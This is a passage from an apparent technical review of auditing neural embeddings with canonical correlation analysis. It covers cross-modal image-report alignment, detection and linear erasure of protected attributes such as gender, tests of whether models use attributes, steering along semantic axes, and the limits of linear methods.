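The common part can be negative, although it looks like a share of variance. Suppose the column records how enlarged a patient's heart is for their body size. The image embedding encodes absolute heart size, which is the sum of the enlargement and the body size, while the report gives only the body size. If enlargement and body size are independent with variance 1, the image predicts the column with an $R^2$ of 0.5 and the text with an $R^2$ of 0. Together they predict it perfectly, because subtracting body size from heart size leaves the enlargement. The common part is

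$$0.5+0-1=-0.5.$$

The text acts as a suppressor here, adding 0.5 to what the image can predict. The common part is the overlap between the image and the text minus the predictive gain from combining them, so it can be near zero even when the overlap is substantial.

Overfitting also distorts the split, because the combined predictor has more weights to estimate than either of the others. If overfitting lowers the combined predictor's held-out $R^2$ from 0.60 to 0.54, the common part rises from 0.30 to 0.36 and the part unique to text falls from 0.10 to 0.04. An auditor with few inputs may therefore overstate the common part.

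This calculation needs separate embeddings for images and text. Many newer models mix both inputs in the same layers, and an auditor can then hold the text fixed and change the image. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, did this with ratings of single words. They asked models how concrete each of 2,082 words is, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how easily each of 2,108 words evokes a mental image, on a scale from 1 to 7. The request stayed the same while the accompanying picture varied. For the model Qwen2.5-VL, the typical errors relative to human ratings were:

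| Words | No image | White image | Matching photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Concrete | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| Hard to picture | 1.64 | 1.65 | 2.34 |
| Easy to picture | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Photographs raised the model's ratings, which improved accuracy for concrete words but reduced it for abstract ones. Fifty people who rated 500 of the words also gave higher ratings when they saw a photograph, but their accuracy did not suffer as broadly as the model's. Telling the model that the image might be irrelevant reduced some of the errors, mainly for words that are hard to picture.

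Linear probes recovered concreteness less well from the model's text positions when a photograph was present. Jiang and colleagues also ran CCA between the model's final-layer representations of the same words with and without an image. The correlations stayed high with a white or random-noise image and fell markedly with photographs. The design explains part of this contrast. A white image is the same for every word, so any constant shift it causes disappears when CCA subtracts the means. Using a different photograph for each word adds variation that the text-only representation cannot match. The probes and ratings are better evidence that the photographs did harm.

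### Strong correlation in a small part of the embedding

Embeddings of medical scans and reports can correlate strongly even when most of the variance in each is unrelated to the other. *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired chest CT scans with radiologists' reports, using separately trained image and text encoders. For 2,025 patients, the first canonical correlation was 0.87, but the nine shared directions detected held only 8% of the variance in the image embeddings and 7% in the report embeddings. Across the encoder combinations tested, the share of image variance ranged from 0.5% to 10.5%.

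This share determines whether one can match scans to reports without known pairs. Such methods compare distances among scans with distances among reports. If the shared directions hold 8% of the variance, they contribute 8% of the average squared distance between two scans, however well they correlate with the reports. All 56 encoder combinations tested on CT matched scans to reports at chance level.

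Sun's group checked that the variance share was responsible by rescaling the shared directions, which barely changes the canonical correlations. They measured error as the fraction of candidates closer than the true match, so chance is 0.5. On COCO, where matching had worked, shrinking the shared directions to a quarter raised the error from 0.29 to 0.49, while the first canonical correlation fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. On CT, enlarging them eightfold lowered the error from 0.50 to 0.32, after the group corrected directions that the method had found with the wrong sign.

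With known pairs, the small share is no longer an obstacle, and the question becomes how many pairs are enough. After reducing each side to $d$ principal components, a direction with squared canonical correlation $r$ stands out from noise once the number of pairs exceeds

$$n^*=d\left(1+\frac1r\right).$$

With 64 components, detecting a correlation of 0.87 takes about 150 pairs, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 775. For the nine directions in the CT data, the formula gives 145 to 1,032 pairs. Sun and colleagues tested the underlying theory on 2,550 combinations of encoder, sample size and dimension, and its predictions of the squared sample correlations had a median error of 0.016. Estimating a direction's weights accurately takes more pairs than detecting the direction.

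They then fitted a ridge regression from image embeddings to report embeddings and applied a classifier trained on report text alone to detect 18 findings. With 200 image-report pairs, this method reached an AUC of 0.754, against 0.733 for CT-CLIP, a contrastive model trained on about 20,000 patients. With 5,994 pairs it reached 0.824. The two methods used different image encoders, so the comparison doesn't show that 200 pairs can replace training data from 20,000 patients. The choice of image encoder accounted for 99% of the variation in AUC on CT, and the choice of text model for less than 1%.

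The relation between images and text can also be asymmetric. Gambetti and colleagues took the main directions of variation in the image embeddings and measured how strongly the text embeddings correlated with them along the same directions, giving more weight to directions with more variance. They then swapped the roles of images and text and subtracted the second score from the first. The difference averaged −0.008 on everyday photographs, which is indistinguishable from zero, and +0.049 on medical images. Among the medical datasets, it was +0.082 for ROCO, which covers many types of scan, and +0.015 for MIMIC-CXR, which contains chest X-rays.

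A positive difference means that the text recovers the main image directions better than the images recover the main text directions. Gambetti's group interpret this as a sign that medical images have richer structure than their reports. It seems at least as natural to conclude that the reports have richer structure, because the images fail to recover the reports' main variation. The group suggest that this happens because reports contain standard phrases and severity terms with no consistent visual counterpart, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't identify the cause.

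The score also assumes that both encoders use the same directions for the same content. If the text embeddings were a rotated copy of the image embeddings, every canonical correlation would be 1, but the score could be 0. The assumption is reasonable for CLIP, which finds matches by comparing the two vectors directly.

Across the medical data, the average of the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with how well the models retrieved matching pairs. But no model ever ranked the right report or image first on MIMIC-CXR, while on ROCO the models did so about 4% of the time. A score that only distinguished the two datasets would therefore also correlate strongly with retrieval.

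### Shared variation need not be the relevant variation

A correlation of 0.87 between scans and reports means only that they share linear variation. In the hospital example, that variation could come from the scanner and the report template rather than the patient's illness.

Showing that shared directions are medically relevant requires an outside measure. Sun and colleagues compared how well different parts of the embedding predict the 18 findings. With 1,600 pairs, the shared directions scored 0.055 higher in AUC than the same number of principal components and 0.070 higher than random directions. This is good evidence that the shared part of these embeddings is more informative about those findings than a part of the same size chosen another way. But the classifier learned from labels derived from reports, so it couldn't have learned findings that reports leave out.

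Information outside the shared part can matter just as much. In Holland and colleagues' study, reports did not consistently mention some disease-related concepts in the scans. For an everyday photograph, a caption such as "a nurse at a desk" leaves out the nurse's age and skin colour, which the image embedding may encode. An auditor who examined only the directions shared with captions could miss these attributes.

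Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, propose a procedure called DECAT for cancer data such as tissue slides and gene activity. For a given prediction task, it classifies the signal in each modality as shared, spurious, specific to that modality or absent, and it returns "indeterminate" if the evidence is too weak. It combines four checks:

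1. whether the two modalities agree more than they do after shuffling patients;
2. whether the embedding predicts the outcome better than it predicts shuffled outcomes;
3. whether the predictive signal lies in the shared or the modality-specific part, for models that separate the two;
4. whether the signal stays stable across groups of patients.

A result that is unstable in the last check is labeled "spurious", even if the modalities agree. The auditor doesn't have to know which confounder caused the instability.

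On simulated data with known answers, DECAT recognised shared signal in 95–98% of cases when it used embeddings from CCA or a CLIP-style model, but it never recognised modality-specific signal in those embeddings. With CCA, DECAT falsely claimed that a signal was shared more often as the signal became stronger (from 1% to 24%) and as the number of evaluation samples grew from 50 to 1,000 (from almost 0 to 22%). More data made it easier to detect that a signal predicted the outcome, but not to tell whether that signal was shared or modality-specific. DECAT made almost no false claims for models with separate shared and specific parts, often because it returned "indeterminate" for them.

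Some of these errors come from DECAT's rules. CCA and CLIP-style embeddings have no separate parts, so the procedure skips the third check and treats stable signal as shared by default. An auditor with a table could instead divide each column's variance between the modalities, which would reveal a signal that only the slides contain. This would not remove confounding, because a batch effect present in both modalities would appear in the shared part.

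Steiner and colleagues also applied DECAT to 8,979 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. They report that it detected confounding by cancer type that the AUC did not reveal, and that models without separate parts falsely detected shared signal in most cases where there was none. Some of the outcomes used to represent shared signal were canonical variates computed from the same kinds of data. For those outcomes, "shared" meant linearly correlated by definition, so the test could not show whether the correlation was biological.

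Even a signal correctly labelled "shared" is only consistent with shared biology. It is the strongest evidence when the modalities are independent measurements, such as a tissue slide and a gene-activity assay of the same tumour. A radiologist writes a report while looking at the scan, so agreement between report and scan is weaker support for a diagnosis than agreement between scan and biopsy.

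## Detecting protected attributes and testing whether a model uses them

An embedding trained only on film ratings can reveal whether a rater is a man or a woman. Sex, age and ethnicity are protected attributes, which means that law or policy forbids basing many decisions on them. CCA can detect these attributes in an embedding, but the auditor has to intervene in the model to test whether the model uses them.

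### People as rows of ones and zeros

The auditor one-hot encodes each attribute, as with class labels. Two columns for gender and seven for age bands make nine, but one column in each group is redundant, so the table yields at most seven canonical correlations.

In *EXTRACT*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran this audit on MovieLens, a public collection of a million film ratings by 6,040 users. They trained embeddings of users and films to predict ratings, without any facts about the users. CCA gave higher correlations between the user embeddings and the users' actual attributes than for any of 100 shuffled pairings. On balanced samples, where guessing would be right half the time, linear classifiers identified gender with 73% accuracy and occupation with 59%. The researchers describe this as the first use of CCA to detect bias.

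They also embedded 5,407 research papers using each paper's authors, affiliations, citations and subject areas. A classifier could then identify a paper's conference from among 20 in 55% of cases, against a baseline of 13%.

How the auditor codes the attributes limits what the audit can find. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for older women and younger men, and −1 for younger women and older men. If the four groups are equally common, the coordinate correlates with neither gender nor age, so an audit with separate gender and age columns finds nothing. A table with one column for each of the four combinations would give a canonical correlation of 1.

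### Embeddings as sums of attribute vectors

If attributes combine additively, the embedding of an older woman is a vector for women plus a vector for older people. Testing this on a whole table means solving $AX=U$, where $A$ encodes the attributes as ones and zeros, $U$ holds the embeddings and each row of $X$ is the vector for one attribute value. *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this test for words and sentences as well as users.

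Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, applied it to combinations that the fit had not included. They left out one combination, estimated the attribute vectors from the others and added up the relevant ones. With two genders and two age bands, the prediction is

$$\hat u_{\text{woman, older}}=u_{\text{woman, younger}}+u_{\text{man, older}}-u_{\text{man, younger}}.$$

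MovieLens users fall into 14 groups by gender and age band. The predicted and actual average embeddings for these groups had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and the prediction was closest to the correct group 94% of the time.

This is good evidence that gender and age have nearly additive effects on the group averages. It does not mean that an individual's embedding is mostly a sum of demographic vectors, because averaging about 430 users per group cancels most of what distinguishes them. Guo's group computed canonical correlations on individual users, and the leading ones were about three times as high as in shuffled data. Chance alone would give a first correlation of about 0.12 for data of this size, so the real one was probably a little under 0.4. The attributes would then explain at most about 14% of the variance in the individual embeddings. In the 2023 study, Guo and colleagues added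 occupation, which split the users into 241 much smaller groups. The share of groups they could identify correctly fell from 79% to 23%, though it never exceeded 8% in shuffled data.

The 2025 study also used 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts, such as "location" or "genre". There were 90 combinations, and the researchers again averaged the embeddings within each one. They tested SBERT, an encoder trained to give similar sentences similar embeddings, an OpenAI embedding model and the language model Llama 2:

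| Model | Cosine similarity, real labels | Cosine similarity, shuffled labels | Correct combination among the five nearest, real | Correct combination among the five nearest, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Llama has the highest cosine similarity but the worst retrieval, because its embeddings all point in similar directions. It has no CCA result because its 4,096 coordinates outnumber the sentences, which would have made every canonical correlation 1.

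They conclude from snapshots of BERT, an older language model, that additive structure emerges during training. Before training, the cosine similarity was 0.988 with both real and shuffled labels. After 20,000 steps, it was 0.88 with real labels and 0.77 with shuffled ones. But the retrieval results suggest otherwise, because the untrained network already placed the correct combination among the five nearest 44% of the time, compared with 48% for the fully trained one. Even random weights preserve a sentence's words, which largely determine its concepts, so much of the retrieval score may not reflect anything BERT learned.

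Word embeddings were much less additive. The researchers predicted the embeddings of 278 words such as "weightily" from vectors for their roots and suffixes, and the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings was only 0.44.

### Proxies

The MovieLens embeddings reveal gender because men and women rate films differently on average. An accurate record of someone's taste is therefore a proxy for their gender, meaning that it carries information about gender without recording it. Proxies can be harmless, as when an embedding of a paper's subject helps to predict the conference where the paper appeared. Guo's group treated the conference as sensitive only as an example.

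Suppose an encoder reduces each job application to one number, the applicant's years of experience, and experience correlates 0.3 with sex. The embedding then also correlates 0.3 with sex, and with enough applicants that correlation will be statistically significant in a permutation test. Once the auditor adjusts for experience, the embedding has no remaining variation that could correlate with sex.

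Whether this makes the embedding acceptable depends on the decision it supports. An employer usually has a good reason to consider experience, but a much weaker reason to consider a postcode, which might predict ethnicity just as well. CCA can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't measure whether information is relevant to the job. A model with no direct record of the attribute can still treat people unfairly by using a proxy. To find unfair treatment, the auditor has to compare the decisions made about people who are alike in the respects that should matter.

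### When every canonical correlation is zero

An auditor who decides that an embedding should not contain an attribute can try to remove it with concept erasure, which changes the embedding so that a given class of predictors can no longer predict the attribute. For linear predictors, the goal is to bring every canonical correlation between the embedding and the attribute to zero.

With $Z$ as the table of attributes, the canonical correlations are all zero exactly when the whitened cross-covariance $K=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1/2}$ is zero. If both covariance matrices are invertible, this happens exactly when $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero, meaning no embedding coordinate covaries with any column of $Z$, because multiplying a nonzero matrix by invertible matrices can't produce zero. For class labels, the auditor first drops one redundant column to make $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ invertible.

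Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that this is also the condition under which no linear predictor of the labels does better than a constant. The theorem holds for losses that are convex in the prediction, such as squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. It does not cover accuracy. The proof starts from the covariance between the embedding and the column for class $j$, which makes up a share $p_j$ of the inputs:

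$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z_j)=p_j\left(\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=j]-\mathbb{E}[X]\right).$$

The covariances are therefore all zero exactly when every class has the same mean embedding. Two steps connect this to prediction.

1. **Equal means make linear predictors useless.** With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average prediction for that class (Jensen's inequality). A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction for the class's mean embedding. If all the means are equal, this value is the same for every class, and a predictor that always outputs it does at least as well.
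2. **Unequal means make some linear predictor useful.** Under cross-entropy, the best constant predictor gives each class a probability equal to its share $p_j$. The slope of the loss with respect to the embedding's weights for class $j$ is then $\mathbb{E}[(p_j-Z_j)X]=-\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z_j)$. If this is not zero, a small change in the weights lowers the loss.

The theorem applies to one set of classes that don't overlap. If the auditor removes the covariance with separate columns for gender and age, a linear predictor can't predict either attribute on its own, but it might still identify older women, as in the example with four groups. To prevent this, the auditor needs a column for each combination of gender and age.

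### What removal costs

Many edits satisfy this condition, including replacing every embedding with zeros. LEACE is the edit that changes the embeddings least, in mean squared distance, among all those that apply a linear map and add a constant. It is

$$r(x)=x-\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}(x-\bar x),$$

where $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{XZ}$. The edit whitens the embedding, finds the part that covaries with the attribute, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. In the terms of CCA, it removes every embedding-side variate whose canonical correlation is above zero.

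In the running example with two coordinates and one column, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{1.22\,z_1-0.78\,z_2}{0.58}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

LEACE uses the filter to measure how much of the property is present, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. The mean squared change is 0.69, out of a total variance of 2. Deleting the embedding's component along the pattern also prevents linear prediction of the property, but the mean squared change is 1.48. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept's direction is equivalent to LEACE when the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

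Before LEACE, a common approach was to train a linear classifier, delete the direction it relied on and repeat. In *EXTRACT*, Guo and colleagues did this ten times for the MovieLens embeddings. Repetition was necessary because a classifier's weights are a filter, and deleting along a filter usually leaves some of the property behind. The researchers also measured how much worse the embeddings became at predicting ratings:

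| Embedding | Accuracy for the attribute | Typical error in predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original, gender | 73% | 0.88 |
| After removing gender | 54% | 0.93 |
| Original, age | 72% | 0.88 |
| After removing age | 62% | 1.01 |
| Untrained | 50% | 1.26 |

Removing only part of the age information eliminated about a third of the embedding's advantage over an untrained one. Some loss is unavoidable if age and taste are related. In the job example, removing sex from the single number requires deleting experience altogether.

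For the research papers, Guo's group shifted the embeddings so that every conference had the same mean, which is the condition in the theorem. Accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, but this edit requires knowing each paper's conference. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes another edit that uses the true labels, and warns that that edit can make more of the information available to nonlinear predictors.

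Full erasure can also remove much of the embedding when the table is wide, because it deletes one dimension for every independent column that covaries with the embedding. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the embedding has four independent factors and the table contains a noisy copy of each, with correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Full erasure deletes the entire embedding, although the last two copies each explain only 9% of the variance in their factors.

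Their alternative removes only the canonical directions whose correlation reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would delete the first two factors and keep the others. They developed the method to find out what a clinical model learns from raw data beyond the features experts use, and they accept that complete erasure is better for fairness and privacy. At that threshold, a combination of protected attributes with a correlation of 0.49 would stay in the embedding, and a linear probe could recover 24% of the combination's variance.

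### From presence to use

Erasing an attribute at an intermediate layer also provides a test of whether the model uses it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues named this approach amnesic probing. It has four steps:

1. Fit an erasure for the attribute at one layer.
2. Run the model on new inputs, apply the erasure at that layer and let the later layers continue from the edited representation.
3. Measure how the behaviour changes, for example by counting how many decisions are different.
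4. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and compare.

The auditor also removes random directions for comparison, because any damage to a representation can change the output. Suppose a model that screens job applications changes 8% of its decisions when the auditor erases the direction associated with sex, but only 1% when the auditor erases a random one. The difference suggests that the decisions depend on something in the direction associated with sex.

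If decisions change more after erasing the direction for sex than after erasing a random direction, this only suggests that the model uses sex, because a random direction is a weak control. In a representation with 768 coordinates, a random direction holds 0.13% of the variance on average. If the direction for sex holds 5%, erasing it removes almost 40 times as much variance, and that alone could change the decisions more. A fairer comparison uses control directions with about the same variance as the erased one.

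Erasing sex removes the average difference between men and women in everything the representation encodes, including proxies for sex such as experience. If the model's decisions change, the reason may be that it lost information about experience, not sex itself. To check, the auditor can regress sex on experience and erase only the part of sex that experience doesn't predict. If the decisions no longer change, the original effect probably came from experience.

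A model may still use the attribute even if its output doesn't change, because later layers could recover the attribute from other words in the input or from information that survives linear erasure. To prevent recovery from other words, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. They use it to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information.

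### Steering along semantic axes

Researchers can also strengthen a property instead of removing it and observe how the output changes, which they call steering. Two studies compared directions in language models with human ratings of words and then steered along those directions. The ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, who placed words on scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. About 24 people rated each word on each scale.

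Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, examined the vectors that a model assigns to words before any processing. For each of 28 scales, they averaged the vector differences within ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", to get a semantic axis. They then measured how closely 301 other words aligned with each axis. In three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, these values had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with people's ratings of the words on the same scales. Pairs of axes also had higher cosine similarity when people's ratings on the two scales were more closely related, with a correlation of 0.76 in the middle-sized model.

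*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) extended this to the middle layers of two Llama 3 models, where developers usually apply steering. The study used 360 words and 32 scales, and the correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8.

Psychologists have long known that three dimensions capture most of the variation in such ratings: how good, how strong and how active something seems. The later study reduced both the survey and the model's axes to three principal components. The first component was similar in both, but the second and third matched less well. With CCA, which allows any combination of the three components, the correlations were high in all three dimensions. With only 32 rows here, one per scale, unrelated data would produce a first correlation of up to about 0.54 on average, but high correlations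 in all three dimensions are much less likely to arise by chance.

To test whether a model uses the axes, both studies asked it questions such as whether it associates "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel". They then moved the word's vector along a different axis, for example towards "beautiful", and asked again. The answer changed more when the two axes had a higher cosine similarity. In the smallest Gemma model, the effect averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes. In the later study, this effect was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 3-billion-parameter one, but so was the effect on the axis along which the vector was moved.

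In the later study, the researchers changed only the vectors of the word in question and left those of the possible answers alone. The model therefore had to use the altered vectors to produce a different answer, which is better evidence of use than any correlation. The reason the effect spills over to other axes is less clear. If two axes have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving a word one unit along the first also moves it 0.3 units along the second, and the later layers may simply respond to that shift. Alternatively, the model may have learned that beautiful things tend to be kind and infer one from the other. Both explanations predict more spillover between similar axes, because the similarities follow human associations. Removing the part of the steering vector that lies along the second axis would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the spillover persisted, the overlap between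 the axes could not fully explain it.

### What an intervention can break

Spillover makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to one property. If an auditor steers a hiring model along an axis for age and its decisions change, the cause could be another property whose axis is aligned with the age axis, such as health.

One way to reduce the overlap between axes is to whiten the vectors first. When Kozlowski and colleagues tried this, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that the overlap is part of what the words mean, so removing it distorts the properties. This is persuasive for a study of meaning, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model responds to age may accept a less natural axis in exchange for a test that better isolates age.

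Another objection is that an edited representation may be unlike anything the model normally processes, so the output may show how the model handles strange inputs instead of how it uses the property. Both steering studies limited the size of the change to about a third of the vector's length, because the models stayed coherent at that level in trials. Coherent output rules out obvious breakdown, but the edit could still have subtler effects.

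A representation can be abnormal even when every coordinate is within its usual range. In the running example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ have a correlation of 0.8. An edit that produces $z_1=1.5$ and $z_2=-1.5$ leaves each coordinate only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, but the difference $z_1-z_2$ is 4.7 standard deviations from its mean.

Erasure can have a similar effect. Suppose a direction separates men and women into two equally large groups, with averages of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 within each. LEACE sets everyone's value to 0, which is more than three standard deviations from either average. Almost no real input has that value, so the model may react to the unusual value instead of the loss of information about sex. Removing random directions doesn't control for this problem, because the values along most of them have no such gap in the middle.

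An edit that swaps the two groups avoids the gap. *MidSteer* describes a version that reverses the covariance with the concept instead of setting it to zero. If the groups are the same size, this swaps the men's and women's averages. The edited values are typical along that direction, but the rest of the input still describes the original person, so the combination may be unusual. The auditor can therefore measure how far each edited representation lies from the real ones, in standard deviations and accounting for correlations between coordinates, and discard edits outside the normal range.

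## What a linear method cannot show

CCA, LEACE and steering work with weighted sums of coordinates, but a network can encode a property in ways that no weighted sum captures. An auditor who forgets this can mistake a low score for proof that the property is absent, or a high score for a description of how the model computes its output.

### When linearity costs nothing

If the embedding and the table are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of their columns is normally distributed, the canonical correlations account for all the dependence between them. CCA turns the two sides into pairs of variates, and each embedding variate correlates only with its partner from the table. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so there is no dependence between the two sides beyond these pairs.

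This dependence has a simple expression as mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one set of variables reduces uncertainty about another. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a normal variable with variance $s^2$ is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e s^2)$. Knowing one variate of a pair reduces the variance of the other from 1 to $1-\rho^2$, which lowers its entropy by $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$. Adding up the pairs gives

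$$I(X;Y)=-\tfrac12\sum_i\log(1-\rho_i^2).$$

When embeddings and structured data are jointly Gaussian, a canonical correlation $\rho$ of 0.76 corresponds to 0.62 bits of mutual information, and one of 0.3 corresponds to 0.07 bits. A nonlinear probe can't outperform a linear one on such data, because the best prediction of a canonical variate is its partner multiplied by $\rho$. Linear erasure also removes all information about an attribute, because an embedding that has no covariance with the attribute is independent of it.

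Real tables are rarely Gaussian, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the information an embedding shares with a column. If an embedding coordinate and a table column both record the same fair coin toss as 0 or 1, their correlation is 1 and the formula gives infinite information, although a coin toss carries only one bit. The formula can also give zero when the embedding completely determines the column.

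### Properties that no weighted sum recovers

Take an embedding with two independent coordinates, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and a table column $y$ that equals their product:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y=x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

The covariance between $x_1$ and $y$ is $\mathbb{E}[x_1\cdot x_1x_2]=\mathbb{E}[x_2]=0$, and the same holds for $x_2$. Every weighted sum of the coordinates therefore has zero correlation with $y$, and collecting more inputs won't change this. Yet the two coordinates together determine $y$ exactly. LEACE would return this embedding unaltered because there is no covariance to remove.

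Erasure can also leave information behind when it does change the embedding, because LEACE gives every class the same mean but not the same spread. Suppose that after the edit a coordinate is normally distributed around 0 in two equally common groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other. The coordinate doesn't correlate with group membership, but a rule that assigns values more than 1.57 from zero to the more spread-out group, and all other values to the other group, is right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

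A network can also store several items along the same direction at different magnitudes. For example, let one coordinate be $h=100a+10b+c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent random digits from 0 to 9. All three digits can be read from $h$, but the correlation with $h$ is 0.995 for $a$, 0.10 for $b$ and 0.01 for $c$. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found this kind of code in recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. The networks stored the token at each position at its own order of magnitude rather than in its own direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues count this among several strong pieces of evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

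A low score can also come from keeping too few directions. In *P³CA*, Jamzad, Srikanthan and colleagues (2026) reduced embeddings of bowel tissue to three principal components and trained a linear classifier to recognise smooth muscle in patients outside the training set. Balanced accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing, when the components were fitted to the whole image, and 84% when they were fitted to a region matched to that tissue. The embedding and the kind of classifier were the same in both cases, so the embedding already contained the information, in directions along which it varies little across the whole image.

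### When the table's coding is at fault

Suppose an embedding places the seven weekdays evenly on a circle, with coordinates $z_1=\cos(2\pi d/7)$ and $z_2=\sin(2\pi d/7)$, and the table numbers the days from $d=0$ for Monday to $d=6$ for Sunday. The best linear prediction is

$$\hat d=3-z_1-2.08\,z_2,$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.66. It gives Monday a value of 2.0 and Sunday a value of 4.0, because the two days are neighbours on the circle but lie at opposite ends of the column. If the auditor replaces the day number with two columns, the cosine and the sine of the day's angle, both canonical correlations are 1. The embedding encoded the day perfectly, and the fault was in the table.

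An auditor who doesn't suspect a circle can give each day its own column of ones and zeros. The cosine and sine are weighted sums of those columns, so CCA again finds two correlations of 1. Regressing each column separately on the embedding would be misleading. The $R^2$ for Monday is only one third, although a linear classifier that picks the highest-scoring day gets all seven right.

Such circles exist in trained language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped features that point in similar directions. Some groups represented the days of the week or the months of the year, arranged in a circle in calendar order.

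They then tested whether two larger models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. The circle evidently carries nearly all the information that the later layers use about which day the prompt mentions.

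Engels and colleagues point out that their circles are still linear in one sense, because each lies in a two-dimensional plane. CCA can find such a plane if the table has suitable columns. But no recoding of a single column would help in the product example, because the embedding has no product coordinate for the column to match.

A circle also suggests that the points between two days mean something, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early" shifted a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" shifted it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea further in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the days by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost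 all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

The researchers also moved the weekday halfway towards its neighbour and had the model predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by between one and two hours. In web text, the days formed seven clusters once they subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days.

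So the model appears to store seven separate days arranged in a ring. An auditor could not have learned this from the cosine and sine columns, which would fit seven isolated points and a continuous ring equally well. Gupta and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to a continuous quantity such as colour, because weekdays are discrete.

### The case for linear representations

Linear methods are still a reasonable first choice. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions, and much evidence supports it. Engels and colleagues list work that found directions for the longitude and latitude of places, people's birth years, the truth of statements and the positions of pieces in the board game Othello. The networks in those studies were trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

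Linear maps also work between separately trained models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) reports ridge regressions fitted between image models and language models on 1,000 captioned photographs. Predictions on held-out pairs were poor in the earliest image layers and improved with depth. Turning the photographs grey made no notable difference, but removing the foreground objects made the match much worse, so what the models share seems to concern content more than appearance. The paper also describes a 2022 experiment in which Merullo and colleagues connected a frozen image model to a frozen language model through a single linear map. The combined system could caption images and answer questions about them.

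We can expect this because most layers begin by taking weighted sums of their input, which makes a property that lies along a direction available to every unit of the next layer at once. The final layer of a language model computes a score for each possible word as a weighted sum, so the information that decides between two words has to be linearly available in that layer's input.

Linear methods lose little information from the satellite embeddings. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* reports an $R^2$ of 0.98 for elevation and 0.84 for precipitation from ridge regressions over the whole country. The precipitation score is close to that of Rahman's random forests but below the 0.92 of his neural network. If the scores are comparable, most, but not all, of the recoverable information about rainfall is linear.

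A high linear score doesn't mean that a property has one direction that works everywhere. When the researchers fitted probes to small neighbourhoods, the directions for precipitation had a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the national direction, and those for elevation had 0.36. Unrelated directions would give about 0.10. The researchers then moved embeddings by one standard deviation along a probe's direction and looked up the nearest real place, but the property changed by just 0.007 standard deviations. They explain this by saying that the space is curved. However, a probe's weights are a filter for reading out the property, and an edit should instead follow the pattern of how embeddings change with the property, so this test would probably have understated the effect even in a flat space.

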